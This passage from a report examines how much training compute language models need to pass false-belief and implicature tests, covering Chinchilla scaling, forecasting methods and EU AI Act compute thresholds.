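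No OLMo 2 model passes when the sentence uses "thinks". Kouwenhoven and colleagues also used a stricter score that counts an item as right only if the model answers both wordings correctly. The 32B model got 35% of the true-belief items right with the "thinks" wording, so its stricter score on those items can't be higher than 35%.

The test with Carol took less training compute. OLMo 2 7B passed it reliably at 1.7 × 10^23 FLOPs. The Qwen2.5 family needed more, becoming reliable between about 3 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^23 FLOPs, if the models on either side of that change were both trained on 18 trillion tokens.

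Beliefs about beliefs are harder, and performance on them depends more on the prompt than on compute. Steele and colleagues used stories in which, for example, Ben mistakes a red cup for a blue one and Anna knows its real colour. The model has to say which colour Anna would expect Ben to name. Base Qwen2.5 models of every size up to 32 billion parameters failed, usually by giving the real colour. The largest used up to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, more than any other model so far in this comparison. But the 7B and 14B base models got almost every item right when a prompt led them through two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it. The post-trained 7B model scored 94% without that help, compared with 9% for its base version. A model trained with less than a quarter of the 32B model's compute therefore already had most of what the task requires, although tests with the plain prompt alone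 would have put the requirement above 3.5 × 10^24 FLOPs.

None of these base models reached human level on either test. On implicature, OLMo 2 32B scored about 11 points below the human score of 86.2%. It used about 7.5 times as much compute as OLMo 2 7B and scored 3.8 points higher. If each further 7.5-fold increase gained the same amount, reaching the human score would take nearly 300 times the 32B model's compute, or about 4 × 10^26 FLOPs. At the faster rate of improvement seen in the Qwen3 models, it would take about 35 times the 32B model's compute, or 4 to 5 × 10^25 FLOPs.

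These projections are very rough. Chance can move each score by nearly four points, so the real gain between the two OLMo 2 models could be close to zero or about twice the measured gain. Better prompts could also close part of the gap without extra training.

The false-belief scores show how misleading this kind of projection can be. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' results, average accuracy rises from 57% for OLMo 2 7B to 73% for OLMo 2 32B. If that trend continued, accuracy would reach the human score of 82.7% at around 4 × 10^24 FLOPs. But Trott and colleagues tested the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on the same passages, and it scored no higher than 73.4%, although its training used about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOPs by Walsh and colleagues' estimate, five times as much as OLMo 2 32B's. The compute needed for human-level performance on this test is therefore unknown, and performance may depend more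 on the training text than on the amount of compute.

### Why these ranges are not a law

A range such as 3.5 × 10^22 to 3.9 × 10^23 FLOPs depends on which models developers released. There is no OLMo 2 model between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and one with 3 billion would probably narrow the range without changing the ability itself.

Models in the same family also differ in more than size. The 13B version of OLMo 2 has more layers and a greater width than the 7B version, and it was trained on more tokens. Walsh and colleagues also doubled the batch size for the 13B model and tripled the peak learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters. Any of these differences could have affected when the model learned to use what David saw.

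The results for each model size also come from a single training run. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with small transformers showed that, near a threshold, the random seed can determine whether a model learns a skill. If OLMo 2 7B had an unlucky seed, or the 13B model a lucky one, the range could shift by several times with the same recipe. The false-belief scores are based on only twelve stories.

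A better estimate would come from training several sizes of model on the same text, with several seeds each, and testing every checkpoint on all four versions of the stories. Du and colleagues did most of this for other abilities. Training their three main models took between 2.7 × 10^22 and 4.8 × 10^23 FLOPs, which covers the whole range where the false-belief threshold seems to lie. Running the wine passages on checkpoints like theirs would show whether models of different sizes begin to pass at the same compute, the same loss, or neither.

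## Why the required compute changes, and how well it can be predicted

Even if models of every size began to pass the wine test at the same pre-training loss, they would pass at different numbers of FLOPs, because models of different sizes can reach different losses with the same compute. Better text and training methods also change the required compute.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters. They fitted one formula to the final losses:

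L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody's next word is fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from a network of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from a limited amount of training text. With the published constants, this becomes

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

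GPT-3's training took 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs. Training a network a quarter of the size on four times as much text would take the same amount of compute.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Extra loss from size | Extra loss from text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 43.75 billion | 1.2 trillion | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1.96 |

The smaller network ends at a lower loss mainly because GPT-3 was trained on too little text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with about the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher.

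The constants are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, refitted the formula using data recovered from the original plots. With the new constants, the gap between the two models in the table shrinks from about 0.04 to less than 0.02.

### From a loss threshold to a range of FLOPs

Suppose an ability appears when the loss on Chinchilla's training text falls to 2.0. For a network of a given size, the formula gives the number of training tokens needed to reach that loss, and the 6ND rule converts that number into FLOPs.

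| Parameters | Tokens needed for a loss of 2.0 | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | never reaches it | – |
| 3 billion | 35 trillion | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| 7 billion | 3.4 trillion | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| 13 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 70 billion | 0.43 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| 175 billion | 0.31 trillion | 3.3 × 10^23 |

The FLOPs needed to reach the same loss threshold therefore vary sixfold. The 1-billion-parameter network never reaches it because its size alone adds 0.35 to the loss, and the threshold allows an increase of only 0.31. This could be why OLMo 2 1B failed the wine test even after training on 4 trillion tokens, though nobody has shown that false-belief tracking depends on loss in this way.

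The rows for small models are the least reliable because the original experiments used at most 500 billion tokens. With Epoch AI's constants, the 3-billion-parameter model never reaches 2.0, and the 7-billion-parameter model would need an impossible amount of text.

Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2 isn't valid in this formula, because they used a different tokenizer and different text. Suppose a model's losses on a passage add up to 400. If the tokenizer splits the passage into 200 tokens, the average loss is 2.0. If it splits the passage into 160 longer tokens, the average is 2.5, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes this effect of the tokenizer, but some kinds of text are also easier to predict than others. A model trained on a lot of repetitive computer code could have a low average loss and still be poor at predicting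 dialogue.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites work which found that models with the same loss had the same abilities across different sizes, architectures and tokenizers, provided the training data stayed the same. Models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities.

### Better text, longer training and distillation

Better training text can greatly reduce the compute a model needs. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li, Fang and colleagues filtered a huge web crawl and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the result. It performed about as well as Llama 3 8B across 53 language tests but took 6.6 times less compute to train. The gain may not carry over to learning intent, because a filter that favours clear explanations could discard fiction and casual conversation, where people hint, joke and act on mistaken beliefs.

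Developers also raise the apparent requirement by training small models far longer than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per parameter, OLMo 2 7B had 579 and Qwen3 0.6B had 60,000. By the formula, OLMo 2 7B used about a third more compute than a model with the best balance of parameters and training tokens would need to reach the same loss, and Qwen3 0.6B used about 22 times as much as such a model would need. Qwen3 0.6B used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOPs, the least of any model in the implicature table, but a better-balanced model might do as well with about 6 × 10^21. That estimate applies the formula far outside the range of the original experiments.

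Distillation has the opposite effect, making a model's training compute look smaller than it was, because a FLOP count for the small model usually leaves out the compute used to train the larger one it learned from. Kou and colleagues note that the post-trained Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 30B were distilled from larger ones. If the teacher was Qwen3 32B, trained on the same 36 trillion tokens, its pre-training took 53 times as much compute as the 0.6B model's. The base models were not distilled this way, but their training text included material written by earlier Qwen models.

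### Algorithmic progress

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text. In results from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a model from late 2024 would need about 3 × 10^21 FLOPs to match GPT-3 at predicting text, about a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-3. None of the implicature studies tested a recent base model trained with so little compute.

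*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the threshold for intent has fallen this fast. In its experiments, most of the innovations tested produced less than a tenfold gain combined. Much larger gains came from switching from an older type of recurrent network to transformers, and from rebalancing parameters and text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. The benefits of these two changes grow with compute, so developers of small models gained much less than developers of large ones.

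The largest gains came from switching to transformers and from training on more text for a given model size. Every model in the implicature and false-belief tables is already a transformer, and most were trained on plenty of text for their size, so their compute thresholds may not keep halving every eight months.

### How children compare

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, and OLMo 2 7B trained on roughly 30,000 times that many. Most children can predict where Maxi will look for his chocolate by about age six, well before they have heard 100 million words.

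The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller et al., 2023) reports that the winning systems beat some models trained on trillions of words. Those systems learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so their success doesn't show what next-token training can do alone. The winner of the second round combined this method with next-token training (Hu, Mueller et al., *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, 2024).

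In the second round, systems trained with more FLOPs also generally scored higher, even though the amount of text was capped. Developers can spend more compute on the same text by training a larger network or going over the text more times. Still, a network with 100 million parameters that reads 100 million words ten times uses only about 8 × 10^17 FLOPs, less than 1/40,000 of the lower end of the range for false beliefs.

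The competition mainly shows that models can learn a lot of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. Its evidence on intent is weaker. In Askari and colleagues' test of Grice's rules, a small model trained on up to 100 million tokens scored more than halfway from chance to the children's score, but it only had to pick the more sensible of two replies.

Children also see what people are looking at, hear their tone of voice and find out what happens when they misunderstand. This extra information could be why they need fewer words than models do, though adding it to models isn't easy. In the second BabyLM round, no system that learned from both images and text beat the organisers' baselines.

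### A forecast from two points

Ruis and colleagues made an early forecast of the scale at which imitation alone would reach human level on implicature. They compared versions of GPT-3 with 6.7 and 175 billion parameters and found that accuracy rose by 0.04 percentage points per billion parameters. By linear extrapolation, a model would need 642 billion parameters to reach human-level accuracy. Training it on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOPs.

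OLMo 2 32B used almost exactly that much, 1.3 × 10^24 by Walsh and colleagues' estimate, and scored 75.5%, nearly 11 points below the human average of 86.2%. A difference in prompts could explain why it fell short of the forecast. The figure of 642 billion can only be reproduced if the line starts from GPT-3's score with five examples in the prompt, 68.7%, but OLMo 2 32B was given no examples. Five examples had raised GPT-3's score by 11 points, and the same gain would bring OLMo 2 32B to 86.5%, just above the human average.

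The 32B model probably wouldn't gain that much from five examples, since OLMo 2 7B did no better with four examples in one study than with none in another. Running the 32B model on the same dialogues with five examples would settle the question.

The forecast had deeper problems, whatever the result of that test:

- The straight line assumes that each extra billion parameters helps equally. If each tenfold increase helps equally instead, which is closer to how scaling usually works, the same two scores put human level at about 1,500 trillion parameters.
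- The forecast covers a model with more parameters but no more text. By the Chinchilla formula, enlarging GPT-3 to 642 billion parameters on the same 300 billion tokens would lower its loss only from 2.00 to 1.98. Dividing the compute as OLMo 2 32B did would give about 1.90.
- Other model families didn't follow the line. Ruis and colleagues reported the best size in each family, and for Meta's OPT models that was the 13-billion-parameter version, at 67.4% with five examples. The 175-billion-parameter version did no better.

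### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Extrapolating scores to larger models is even harder when all the small models perform at chance, because there is no trend to extend. Newer methods are meant to detect progress that the ordinary score doesn't show.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) trained small models directly on the task that requires the ability. This makes the ability appear at a smaller scale, and training on more task examples reduces that scale further. By varying the number of examples, the researchers could estimate the scale at which the ability would appear in models without this extra training. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models with up to four times as much compute would have it.

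In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give the model a solution written by an expert, rather than asking it to solve the problem. They record its predictions at each token, such as how highly it ranked the expert's next word and how uncertain it was. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the right steps when given them. These measures predicted later accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of earlier methods. They also predicted how 18 models ranked on hard reasoning tests, with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text.

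The longest-range result comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They make a test easier by giving the model part of a correct solution, hiding some of its words, or letting a stronger model influence each token. Even models that score zero on the original test get some answers right with enough help. The researchers then fit a single curve to both compute and help:

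accuracy = max(F, a + (b − a) × σ(uC + vH + w)).

C is the number of FLOPs on a logarithmic scale, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The other letters are constants fitted to the scores, and F is the score models get before the ability appears. Because C and H are added, any amount of help has the same effect as a particular increase in compute. For example, if u is 2 and v is 4, raising H from 0 to 1 has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in compute. To forecast a larger model's score on the original test, the researchers enter its compute and set H to zero.

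They used models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs to predict how a model trained with a thousand times as much compute would score on school mathematics problems. The prediction was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

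That one forecast relied on a stronger model that had already seen the solutions, and there was only one model at the largest scale to check it against. None of the three methods has been tried on implicature or false beliefs. The hinting method looks the easiest to adapt, since a story could say outright that David didn't see Marta move the wine, and F could be set to the 50% expected from guessing. Some base models solved the problem about Ben and Anna only when a prompt led them through it, which suggests that hints can reveal this kind of partial ability.

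Lourie and colleagues tried to fit scaling laws to networks with 4 to 34 million parameters, and found that small networks are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Even then, forecasts far beyond the data depended heavily on the estimate of E, the loss that no model can remove, and that estimate varied widely from sample to sample. They also cite earlier work in which only 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

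Accurate forecasts are therefore most plausible within a single model family, where the developer keeps the text and training method fixed. A developer could reasonably expect to predict when its next model will track false beliefs. A compute figure that also holds for another developer's model is much harder to predict, because changing the training text can change what a model can do at a given loss.

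### Compute thresholds in European law

Lawmakers still have to choose a figure. The European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOPs of training compute to help identify general-purpose AI models, provided the model can generate language, images or video, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with 10^25 FLOPs poses systemic risk, and the model's developer must notify the Commission and take steps to keep it safe. The Commission can designate other models as posing systemic risk, according to the copy of its guidelines published by PPC Land (2025).

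Neither figure is related to tests of intent. The lower one happens to fall within the range where OLMo 2 models began to track false beliefs. OLMo 2 32B, the best of them on the wine passages, was trained with about an eighth of the compute in the higher figure.

The law covers more compute than the 6ND rule does. A recital in the Act includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, which partly addresses the problem with distillation.

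An amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026 left the main obligations for general-purpose models generally unchanged, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). The Commission has been able to fine the developers of these models since August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Article 51 of the Act (reproduced by ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to update the 10^25 figure when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update by April 2026. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the figure within months.

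Of the two main reasons to update the threshold, one favors raising it and the other favors lowering it. Raising it would keep the rules focused on the most advanced models as developers spend more on training. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. But better methods let developers reach the same abilities with less compute, which favors a lower threshold. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a model that took 10^25 FLOPs in late 2023 could be matched in late 2026 with about 4 × 10^23. The Commission therefore has to decide whether the threshold should follow the most capable models or stay tied to a fixed level of ability.
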